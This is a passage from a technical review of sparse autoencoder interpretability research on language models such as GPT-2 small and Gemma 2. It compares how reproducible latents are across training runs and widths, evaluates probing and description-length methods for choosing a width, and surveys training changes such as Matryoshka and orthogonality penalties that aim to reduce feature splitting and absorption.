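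Paulo and Belrose found much less overlap. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. To compare two SAEs, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs every latent in one with a different latent in the other to maximize total similarity. They ran it once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

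Only 42 percent of latents met this condition. An earlier post by EleutherAI, where the two researchers work, gives 53 percent for the same kind of SAE, and neither publication explains the difference. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents still had no partner in any of the other eight SAEs.

Some of the unmatched latents have clear meanings. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description predicted quite accurately which passages activate it (score 0.865). Its assigned partner in the other SAE has a similarity of only 0.10 and fires on characters inside longer words. One run can therefore miss an interpretable latent that another run finds at the same width.

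Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, provide the closest comparison with the width series. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 activations after layer 7, the same point as the input to block 8. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and used TopK with 64 active latents per token. They measured how often each latent in one SAE had a match in the other 95, using the same decoder similarity threshold of 0.7 as Leask and colleagues. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 percent of the other SAEs.

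| Study | Model and SAE type | Latents | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, ReLU | 3,072 | 94% of latents match in another run |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, TopK | 16,384 | 75% match in another run, on average |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, ReLU | 16,384 | 81% match in at least 95% of runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, TopK | 32,768 | 42% shared between two runs |
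| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, TopK | 131,000 | 30% shared between two runs |

The two GPT-2 results for ReLU SAEs are compatible even though they use different measures. If 81 percent of latents match in at least 95 percent of runs, the average match rate for two runs must be between about 78 and 99 percent, and 94 percent is within that range. For TopK SAEs with 64 active latents, only 52 percent of latents are this stable.

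The type of SAE therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement between studies. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty when they compared SAE types on GPT-2 with about 27,600 latents. They attribute the incomplete overlap to the many local optima of the SAE loss, and suggest that TopK makes the problem worse because a latent's activation jumps to zero when it drops out of the top $k$.

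The pairing method matters much less. Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents share a match, but one-to-one pairing gave nearly the same set of matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1. Paulo and Belrose's results also hardly changed when they used the highest cosine similarity instead of the Hungarian algorithm.

The effect of width depends on the model. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments on Pythia-160M, wider SAEs agreed less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that for TopK SAEs on GPT-2 at layer 7, increasing the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536 lowered the stable share only slightly, from 44.7 to 43.2 percent. (These figures come from a separate comparison across widths, where the stable share at 16,384 latents is lower than the 52 percent above.) The share of unstable latents, which match in at most 5 percent of runs, also fell, from 8.0 to 5.1 percent. At the same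 layer of Pythia-160M, the unstable share rose from 6.2 to 46.8 percent.

Bloom's SAEs use ReLU and an L1 penalty, so these studies suggest that their latents are fairly reproducible, at least at moderate widths. But agreement between runs doesn't show that the latents are the model's own units. The L1 penalty may just reduce the number of solutions that training can reach. The ReLU SAEs were more reproducible than the TopK SAEs but less accurate, explaining 83 percent of the variance compared with 89 percent at similar sparsity. In Anders and colleagues' toy networks, most SAEs learned the same diagonal directions, but these were combinations of the true features.

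### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

The unstable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment have little effect on GPT-2's predictions. They fire on an average of 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable latents. To allow for this, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents also mention word fragments more often. The word "substring" appears in 39 percent of them, compared with 11 percent of the descriptions of stable latents.

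An unstable latent rarely reappears in another run, but the unstable latents as a group occupy much the same subspace of activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues took the unstable decoder directions from one SAE and found the subspace that captures most of their variation. This subspace also fitted the unstable directions of the other SAEs well. Different seeds therefore seem to divide a common subspace in different ways.

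An experiment on artificial data with known features shows how this can happen. The data had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. If some of GPT-2's features are arranged like this, a list of subspaces might be reproducible even if a list of individual latents is not. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

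They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the SAEs' latents could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had found for other models, but few latents reappeared across seeds. This is good evidence that the trained model's stable latents depend on something it has learned. Reproducibility is therefore a better check than a high-scoring description, although a latent that combines two real properties could also be reproducible.

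One could try to build a unique list from only the latents that reappear across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. But some of its latents, all of which had reappeared in a substantial share of runs, became less reproducible during that training. The training objective evidently does not always favour the most reproducible directions.

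### More training data

Longer training makes runs agree more, but some disagreement remains. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their TopK SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. With more tokens, the unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8 percent, while the stable share was still rising slowly at 10 billion.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. They used Gemma 2 2B and the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose:

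| Training tokens | ReLU latents shared with the reference | BatchTopK latents shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

By 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the reference SAEs, although more than half the latents had no strict match. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct almost equally well with largely different latents. In two of the three matched pairs Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so the mismatches probably come from the amount of training data alone.

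The ReLU percentages may not carry over to Bloom's SAEs, which are much sparser. Two of the ReLU SAEs in Ghosh and colleagues' study have 16,384 latents each and activate roughly 900 and 1,300 of them per token, while no SAE in Bloom's width series averages more than 44. GPT2-98304 reconstructs better than GPT2-768, but its latents may be less reproducible because each latent had far less training.

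Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the total amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it will end up with the same latents as one trained on all of it. They assume that training approaches the best possible dictionary and that this dictionary is unique apart from the order of its entries, so their proof doesn't establish whether SAEs have a unique solution.

### Stitching on Pythia and Gemma

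Both accounts of stitching include a second model. Bussmann and Leask used two SAEs for layer 3 of Pythia-410M, and Leask and colleagues used two from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The MSE values can be compared only within a model:

| Model | Latents | L0 | MSE | Loss recovered, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 8,192 | 51.0 | 0.030 | 0.972 |
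| Pythia-410M | 16,384 | 43.2 | 0.024 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 43.4 | 1.72 | 0.980 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32,768 | 41.5 | 1.59 | 0.982 |

In both models, the wider SAE has a lower error with fewer active latents, so a higher L0 cannot explain the improvement. For Pythia, Bussmann and Leask report only "similar results" with stitching. For Gemma, Leask and colleagues again found that adding latents with no close counterpart tends to lower the narrower SAE's error. They could again move smoothly from one SAE to the other.

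However, the threshold that separated novel latents from reconstruction latents fell from 0.7 in GPT-2 to 0.4 in Gemma. A similarity of 0.4 is still far above chance in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. But a latent with a similarity of 0.5 to its closest counterpart would be novel by the GPT-2 rule and a reconstruction latent by the Gemma rule, so the shares of novel latents in the two models are not comparable.

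Overlap with several latents could explain the lower threshold. Suppose the new latent has cosine similarities $c_1, c_2, \dots$ with narrow latents at right angles to one another, and all of them fire at the strengths that best reconstruct it. Inserting the new latent at strength 1 then changes the squared error by

$$2\sum_i c_i^2 - 1$$

With one overlapping latent, the change is zero at a similarity of 0.71, close to the GPT-2 threshold. With three, it is zero when each similarity is 0.41, close to the Gemma threshold. Perhaps latents in the wider Gemma SAE typically overlap with about three latents in the narrower SAE, but Leask and colleagues did not test this.

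The lower threshold also makes swaps less precise. At 0.7, a wide latent can link to at most two orthogonal narrow latents, but at 0.4 it can link to up to six. More links can join latents into larger groups, and each swap must replace a whole group. A smooth transition made of large swaps would be weaker evidence that individual latents in the two dictionaries correspond.

Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. They suspect that this helps explain why another study could match latents across layers. The shared seed might also make the two Gemma dictionaries more alike than independently trained ones would be. Leask and colleagues' same-width check covers only GPT-2, so it does not rule this out.

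### A task where the feature count levels off

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports a toy experiment on small networks that had learned three tasks, each of which was to tell whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. As the dictionary grew, the feature count levelled off if the sparsity penalty was strong enough and kept rising if it was weak. This is evidence that a wider dictionary need not keep splitting the same features.

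The paper does not count latents directly. It computes an effective number of features from each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Ten equally active latents give $F = 10$, but if one of them accounts for nearly all the activation, $F$ is close to 1. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents sometimes fire, but the effective number, $F$, is only 5,600.

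This measure detects splitting among common latents much better than among rare ones. If a latent with a share $p$ of the activation splits into $m$ equal parts that together keep the same share, $F$ is multiplied by $m^p$. Splitting a latent with a tenth of the activation in two raises $F$ by 7 percent, but splitting one with a thousandth raises it by only 0.07 percent. $F$ could therefore stay level as the dictionaries widen even if rare latents are splitting. A level $F$ also doesn't show that the wider dictionaries contain the same directions, because entirely different latents can have the same distribution of activation.

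In the toy task, the plateau probably reflects the small number of features the network needs. But a language model has a long tail of rare features, so a plateau there would be weaker evidence against splitting. Researchers could calculate $F$ for Bloom's eight SAEs without any new training. Testing whether stronger sparsity pressure makes the count level off would require training new SAEs with other L1 coefficients. Even if the count did level off, the SAEs could be less accurate, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too much sparsity makes latents mix features.

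### Untested layers and widths

The width series uses activations from only one point in GPT-2 small, and other layers could behave differently. In TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 22 percent of latents were unstable at layer 4 but only 3 percent at layer 10. Bussmann and Leask had not tried stitching on attention or feedforward outputs, or on much larger models. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, such as those Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

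Larger SAEs can be compared by finding each latent's most similar counterpart, which takes much less computation than the Hungarian algorithm and has given nearly the same results. When EleutherAI ran SciPy's implementation of the Hungarian algorithm on SAEs with 131,000 latents, it took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory, and the running time grows with the cube of the width.

The most useful addition to the width series would be runs with several seeds at every width, especially the two largest, where no study has measured how reproducible ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 are. Bloom's longest run took just over seven hours, so repeating all eight runs with one new seed should take less than 60 hours on similar hardware.

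## Which width works best for a given task?

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try SAEs of several widths and keep whichever suits the task, such as probing, unlearning or steering. They acknowledge that their methods do not identify the right width for a given task. Their evidence that the best width varies comes from two tests on Bloom's width series.

### Predicting a property from one latent

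Sparse probing tests whether a dictionary has a latent for a property that people have labelled, such as the language of a text or whether a product review is positive. The researcher picks the most relevant latent and fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from that latent's activation alone. High accuracy on new texts means the latent closely tracks the property.

Leask and colleagues ran this test on eight datasets and found that the relationship between width and accuracy was complex and differed between datasets. They also ran a version in which the probe could use the top 50 latents.

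Weekday names show how the best width can depend on the task. Suppose half the tokens in a test are weekday names, with all seven equally common. A single latent that fires on every weekday, as in GPT2-768, could correctly classify every token as a weekday or not. In a wide dictionary with only single-day latents, the best latent would fire on only one weekday name in seven and score about 57 percent. But if the task is to tell Monday from the other days, the Monday latent could score 100 percent, while the general latent might do no better than guessing. A probe with 50 latents could combine the latents for all seven days, so splitting would matter much less.

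Some of the variation between datasets could also be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a similar one-latent test five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. Judging by the spread, accuracy differences smaller than about 0.035 are unreliable. A researcher who tries eight widths and keeps the best will also get an inflated score. Even if all eight were equally good, noise would put the highest score about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. The final score should therefore come from examples not used to choose the width.

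### Removing one concept without harming others

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether a dictionary keeps different concepts in different latents. The researcher trains one probe for each class in a dataset, for example one for each profession in a set of biographies. For each class, the researcher then sets the most relevant latents to zero and measures how much accuracy every probe loses. If $A_j$ is the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after the removal of the latents for class $i$, the score is

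$$S = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{i \ne j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If removing each profession's latents lowered its own probe's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2, the score would be 0.28.

Leask and colleagues removed up to 50 latents on two datasets. Scores tended to fall as width increased, though not at every step. Splitting could explain this even if the wide SAEs' latents don't mix classes. Fifty latents are 6.5 percent of GPT2-768 but 0.05 percent of GPT2-98304. If a wide SAE splits a profession across hundreds of latents, removing 50 leaves most of them in place.

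The TPP test is also doubtful. When Chanin repeated it on one SAE with 50 latents removed, the average score was 0.094, and two scores had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With 50 or more latents removed, scores fell during training for every SAE in the study, which would mean that training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends against using TPP to evaluate SAEs, so the drop in scores as width increases is weak evidence for choosing a narrow SAE.

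### Width in later benchmarks

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, as well as Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million. Loss recovered and automated interpretability scores generally rose with width. Absorption got worse, meaning that general latents failed to activate in more of the cases they should cover. Results from probing with a single latent hardly varied with width.

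Most types of SAE also got worse at removing spurious correlations as they got wider. To test this, a researcher trains a classifier on examples in which, say, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, then removes latents related to gender and checks whether the classifier now relies on profession. But in Chanin's tests on artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on this measure than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, so absorption is the main evidence against wide dictionaries in these benchmarks. Someone who needs accurate reconstructions has reason to choose a wide SAE, but may prefer a narrower one when looking for a general latent with few exceptions.

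These trends may not carry over to GPT-2 small. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns in the small model Pythia-160M on tests that use labelled concepts. They attribute the difference to small models representing such concepts less well.

The largest probing comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found almost no effect of width across 113 datasets, using Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. Narrower SAEs did very slightly better on average, but a higher L0 and more latents in the probe made a bigger difference. This is compatible with the results on GPT-2 small, because opposite effects on different datasets can cancel out in an average.

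For probing, though, the more important choice is whether to use an SAE at all. Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to pick a probing method for each dataset, once from five standard methods and once from the same five plus SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone.

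### Choosing a width by description length

A general principle might replace trial and error. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each token, the sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly. With $D$ latents in the dictionary and $B$ bits for each strength, the message needs at most about

$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

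bits. Doubling the width adds one bit for every active latent, because identifying one of twice as many latents takes one more bit. In return, a wider dictionary can usually reach the same error with fewer active latents. The minimum description length principle favours the SAE with the shortest message.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use $B = 7$ for GPT-2, and the second column of the table applies this value to the width series. The third column roughly corrects for differences in error, as explained below.

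| SAE | Description length (bits per token) | After correction for error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-768 | 584 | 584 |
| GPT2-1536 | 695 | 582 |
| GPT2-3072 | 788 | 586 |
| GPT2-6144 | 858 | 574 |
| GPT2-12288 | 904 | 559 |
| GPT2-24576 | 926 | 530 |
| GPT2-49152 | 958 | 509 |
| GPT2-98304 | 1,035 | 554 |

The narrowest SAE has the shortest message, but it also has the largest error, so it saves bits partly by describing less of the activation. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this by setting a maximum error and considering only the SAEs below it. In Bloom's series, this method selects GPT2-768 for a maximum MSE of 3, GPT2-3072 for 2, GPT2-12288 for 1.5 and GPT2-98304 for 1.15. Each width has only one sparsity setting, so the maximum error determines the width.

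To correct for this, one can also count the bits needed to send the remaining error to a fixed, fine precision. If the error shrinks by the same proportion in all 768 dimensions, an SAE with a lower MSE than GPT2-768 saves $384 \log_2(2.72/\text{MSE})$ bits. GPT2-98304 saves about 480 bits, which is more than the extra length of its message. GPT2-49152 has the lowest total, but it is only 45 bits below GPT2-98304, and about 35 of these come from its slightly lower L0. The correction is therefore too crude to show which width is best, but it removes the apparent advantage of the narrowest SAE.

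A proper comparison needs SAEs with the same error. A 768-latent SAE that matched the error of GPT2-98304 would have a shorter description length if it used fewer than about 62 active latents per token. To test whether this is possible, researchers would have to train every width with several L1 coefficients, find the L0 at which each width reaches a chosen error, and compare the description lengths at those points. They should repeat this for several error levels, because the best width may change. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes a more suitable suite for Gemma 2, with widths from about 16,400 to 524,000 and different sparsity settings.

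Even then, the result would depend on measuring L0 consistently. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculated 1,405 bits for Bloom's earlier layer 8 SAE. GPT2-24576 has the same width but needs only 926 bits, and its L0 is much lower than the one reported for Bloom's SAE. This 479-bit difference is larger than the difference between the narrowest and widest SAEs in the series.

The formula also leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore them because the total is fixed and becomes negligible over enough data, whereas *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) includes a model's parameters in the description. At 8 bits per number, the decoder of GPT2-98304 takes about 604 million bits. That adds about 2 bits per token over Bloom's 300 million training tokens but 604 per token over a million tokens, so the best width may also depend on how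 much text the dictionary has to describe.

### Strokes in handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with different widths and L0 values on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, after training them to the same test error, an MSE of about 0.015. Wide SAEs with few active latents learned features that looked almost like whole digits from the dataset, while narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features resembled pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

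This result is encouraging because strokes are reusable parts and the SAE learned them without supervision. But the researchers judged the features by eye and used a single error level. A language model's activations may not have an equally natural middle level between fragments and whole examples.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the shortest description consists of atomic features. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, analysed a dictionary with two latents for three concepts. In one case, a latent that combines concepts $i$ and $j$ gives a lower error than a latent for $j$ alone whenever

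$$P(i \text{ and } j) > P(j \text{ without } i)$$

The combined latent therefore does better when $j$ occurs with $i$ more than half the time, even if the two are separate concepts in the data. The proof assumes directions at right angles and concepts that are either present or absent, so it does not predict how often this happens in GPT-2 small.

### If the units depend on the question

The advice to choose a width by task is part of a wider change in interpretability research. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress on test tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also co-wrote Leask and colleagues' paper. On this view, an SAE can be useful without finding a model's true units, and a poor choice of width will show up as poor results on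 the task.

Choosing a width for each task works best when there is a reliable test, which usually means labelled examples. But with labelled examples a researcher can also train an ordinary probe, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes generally do better than SAEs. SAEs have a clearer advantage when nobody knows in advance what to look for, which is the use that *Position* (2025) recommends. There are then no labels for choosing the width, so the pragmatic advice helps least in that situation.

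If the units depend on the task, some questions also no longer have a single answer. GPT-2 small would have no fixed number of features at layer 8, only the number of latents a given SAE uses. It also becomes harder to show that a model does not represent something, since a dictionary that suits one task may leave out what matters for another. A commenter on the post about the pragmatic approach objected more broadly that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely had a use anyone could have named beforehand. Basic questions about a model's units might be worth pursuing for the same reason, even if no current task depends on the answer.

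Researchers can check whether a finding survives a change of width. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared how the script, wording, language and meaning of a text affect the latents of Gemma 3 27B. The results were nearly identical with 16,000 and 262,000 latents. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) looked at latents that changed when a model received further training on a task, and classed some of the changes as collateral. For training on tool use, the collateral share at layer 22 was 42.5 percent with 16,000 latents, 26.0 percent with 65,000 and 12.0 percent with 262,000. Collateral change was still visible at the largest width, but anyone reporting how much there was has to name the dictionary used.

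## Can a dictionary be trained whose latents do not split or decompose?

A researcher who picks a width for each task accepts that wide dictionaries will split broad latents. The usual loss rewards finer and combined latents, so the alternative is to change how the SAE is trained. Researchers have proposed several such changes and tested most of them on larger models, chiefly Gemma 2 2B. Two also have results on GPT-2 small, though not on Bloom's width series.

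### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. In the main experiment of *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the full dictionary has 65,536 latents, and its first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents also have to work as dictionaries of their own. Training minimises the sum of their errors:

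$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is a term that revives dead latents. Sparsity comes from the BatchTopK rule.

This loss penalizes absorption, unlike the loss of an ordinary SAE. Suppose the "starts with S" latent belongs to the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent only to a larger one. If the general latent fires on "short" with strength $1-\delta$ instead of 1, the larger dictionary can make up the difference, but the smallest one cannot, so its squared error on that token rises by $\delta^2$.

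Nested training reduces absorption, but it mixes features slightly through hedging, in which a latent takes in part of a feature that its dictionary lacks. For example, a specific feature might accompany a general one a fifth of the time, and only the larger of two nested dictionaries might have a latent for it. If the two dictionaries' errors count equally, the general latent that minimises the combined error contains about 11 percent of the specific feature. It would contain 20 percent if the small dictionary trained alone, and none if only the larger dictionary's error counted.

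On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on first letters, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed an average of one latent per first letter, while the ordinary SAE needed three. But it explained slightly less of the variance of the activations, 70 percent instead of 72 percent, and took about 50 percent longer to train. As the dictionaries grew, a meta-SAE explained a rising share of ordinary SAEs' decoder directions, while the share for Matryoshka SAEs stayed at around 40 percent. Matryoshka dictionaries are therefore harder to decompose, though a meta-SAE can still find much shared structure in them.

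Matryoshka SAEs still learn specific latents. In a small model trained on children's stories, a 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a "Lily" latent too, but its general latent for female words also fired on the name. The "Lily" latent then only has to add what distinguishes Lily from other female names, so it is less likely to contain the general property.

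These benefits may not carry over to GPT-2 small. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the drop in absorption on another layer of Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3 8B. But in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on the input to block 7 of GPT-2 small. The Matryoshka SAE had the highest average first-letter absorption of the types they compared, at each of three sparsity levels. The difference could come from the model or the training settings.

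The method also requires choosing several widths instead of one. With three nested dictionaries instead of five, the SAE preserved the model's predictions better but had more absorption. With ten, it had slightly less absorption but preserved predictions less well and had worse interpretability scores. The method provides no basis for calling one series of widths correct, so it helps more with atomicity than with uniqueness.

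### A core that survives retraining

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a small set of latents that stay useful when the rest of the dictionary is retrained from scratch. They began with a published Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B that has about 65,000 latents. They scored each latent in its smallest nested dictionary by multiplying the latent's activation by the gradient of the model's loss along the latent's decoder direction. This score estimates how much the latent matters for predicting the next token. They kept the smallest set of latents that made up 90 percent of the total score.

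Martin-Linares and Ling copied the encoder directions of this core into a new SAE and kept them fixed. All other parameters started from random values, including the core's decoder directions and firing thresholds. They then trained the SAE, selected a new core and repeated the process. After seven rounds, 197 latents were in both of the last two cores.

This is weaker stability than reappearing across seeds. Training could not change a core latent's encoder direction, so the latent could disappear only by scoring too low in the next selection. As a control, Martin-Linares and Ling trained an SAE with 197 random encoder directions as its core. That SAE almost stopped using the random directions, while an SAE with the distilled core kept using its core. This shows that the selected directions are better than random ones, but a harder comparison would use encoder directions from latents that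 failed the selection. A test of reproducibility would train several SAEs with nothing fixed and check whether the 197 latents return.

The core also depends on the sparsity setting. With 20 to 80 active latents per token outside the core, few core latents carried over from one round to the next. Many carried over with 160 or 320, but training broke down with 640. The researchers acknowledge that a core latent may behave differently after retraining, because its threshold and its effect on the reconstruction can change. Even if all 197 core latents were stable, they would make up only 0.3 percent of the dictionary, so a complete list would still need many latents whose stability is unknown.

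### Pushing decoder directions apart

Splitting and composition both produce latents with similar directions, so penalising similarity could reduce both. At each training step, OrtSAE randomly divides the dictionary into chunks of 8,192 latents and penalises the squared cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the chunk. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.095 for OrtSAE, 0.220 for a BatchTopK SAE and 0.015 for a Matryoshka SAE. The penalty slightly reduced the variance explained, from 84.3 to 83.6 percent.

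A meta-SAE explained 34 percent of OrtSAE's decoder directions, compared with 49 percent for the BatchTopK SAE. This is weak evidence that OrtSAE's latents are more atomic, because directions that are further apart are harder to compress whatever they mean, and even random directions would do well on this test. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises similarity between all pairs of directions, but random directions already come close to the minimum of such a penalty when a dictionary has many more directions than dimensions. *C2R* (2026) works on the activations instead, partly to protect rare latents that a uniform penalty might destroy.

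Levinson used a more selective penalty, which applies to a latent only to the extent that a meta-SAE, trained alongside the main SAE, can rebuild it. If $d_i$ is a decoder direction and $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, the main SAE's loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

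where $n$ is the number of latents, $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly it fades as the meta-SAE's error grows. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and directions of length one, a latent's penalty is 0.90 if the error is a tenth of its squared length, and 0.45 if it is four fifths. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE, which can therefore find new shared directions as the latents move away from the old ones.

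Levinson tested this on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, a bigger version of GPT-2 small, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents. The comparison was an identical SAE without the penalty. To measure co-occurrence, Levinson correlated whether two latents were on or off across tokens and averaged the size of this correlation over all pairs. The results for $\sigma^2 = 1$ were:

| Penalty strength $\lambda_2$ | Change in co-occurrence | Change in squared error |
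|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.8% | +3.5% |
| 0.3 | −7.5% | +9.3% |
| 1.0 | +2.8% | +19.6% |

Levinson writes that the effect grows steadily with the strength of the penalty, but the last row contradicts this. The middle row shows the best result of nine combinations.

Even the 7.5 percent figure may overstate the penalty's effect. The SAE trained without the penalty had an average correlation of 0.00227, but four other SAEs trained without it averaged about 0.00215 and differed from one another by only about 0.00001. If Levinson measured all of them the same way, the penalty lowered co-occurrence by only about 2 percent relative to those four.

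The interpretability results are also mixed. A language model received a description of a latent and had to tell real examples from altered ones, where a score of 0 meant guessing and 1 was perfect. The average score was 0.230 without the penalty and 0.248 with it, an increase of 7.6 percent. But when Levinson paired each latent with its closest counterpart in the other SAE, the latent from the SAE trained with the penalty scored higher in only 51.6 percent of pairs.

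Levinson's best examples are words with several uses. The ordinary SAE has one latent for "too", while the penalised one has a latent for "too" as in "too hot" and another for "too" as in "me too". Similarly, one latent for "let" becomes three, for suggestions ("Let's go"), changes of topic ("Let me now turn to") and permission. But these are finer splits, which wider dictionaries produce anyway. Most of the finer latents also score lower than the latent they replace. The original "too" latent scored 0.73, and the new ones scored 0.68 and 0.17.

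Splitting the Einstein latent into science, fame and Germany would replace a specific latent with several general ones, because all three apply to Einstein at once. Splitting the "too" latent instead produces two more specific latents, because each use of the word normally has only one of its two senses. This is an improvement if the original latent merely lumped together two unrelated properties. But if GPT-2 large also represents the word "too" regardless of its sense, the new dictionary may have lost a real feature. Levinson's results don't show which is the case.

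In an example from Gemma 2 9B, the ordinary SAE has one latent for both edible cookies and browser cookies. The SAE trained with the penalty has one latent for edible cookies, but it splits browser cookies between two latents that cover nearly the same uses.

Training a new meta-SAE on each finished dictionary and comparing how much of the dictionary it explains would test atomicity more directly than measuring co-occurrence, which can also fall because of splitting. In Bloom's width series, Clarke and colleagues found that latents became more independent as the dictionaries got wider.

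### Groups of directions

The remedies so far keep one direction per latent. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that this forces an SAE to split any feature that needs several dimensions. Suppose a feature has size $t$ and its values fill a continuous range of directions in $d$ dimensions. If at most $k$ latents can be active for it, with $k$ smaller than $d$, then reducing the error to $\varepsilon$ takes at least

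$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ does not depend on the error. For a continuous circle, which has two dimensions, and one active latent, this lower bound doubles each time the allowed error is halved. For a six-dimensional feature and one active latent, it grows 32-fold. If $d$ latents can be active together, $d$ are enough. The argument doesn't cover features with a few separate values, such as the weekdays in GPT-2 small appear to be, because seven latents can match seven points exactly.

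Subspace-aware SAEs (SASA) therefore use groups of directions. In the main GPT-2 experiment, the dictionary has 4,096 groups of six directions, or 24,576 directions. The encoder computes a vector of six numbers for each group, and the 20 groups with the longest vectors become active. Within an active group, all six numbers can take any value, including negative ones, so the SAE gains no sparsity by giving "Monday" and "Tuesday" separate directions. A penalty also discourages each group from using more dimensions than necessary.

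Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three ordinary types that had the same number of directions, training tokens and active directions (120 per token). Their activations came from one block before those of the width series:

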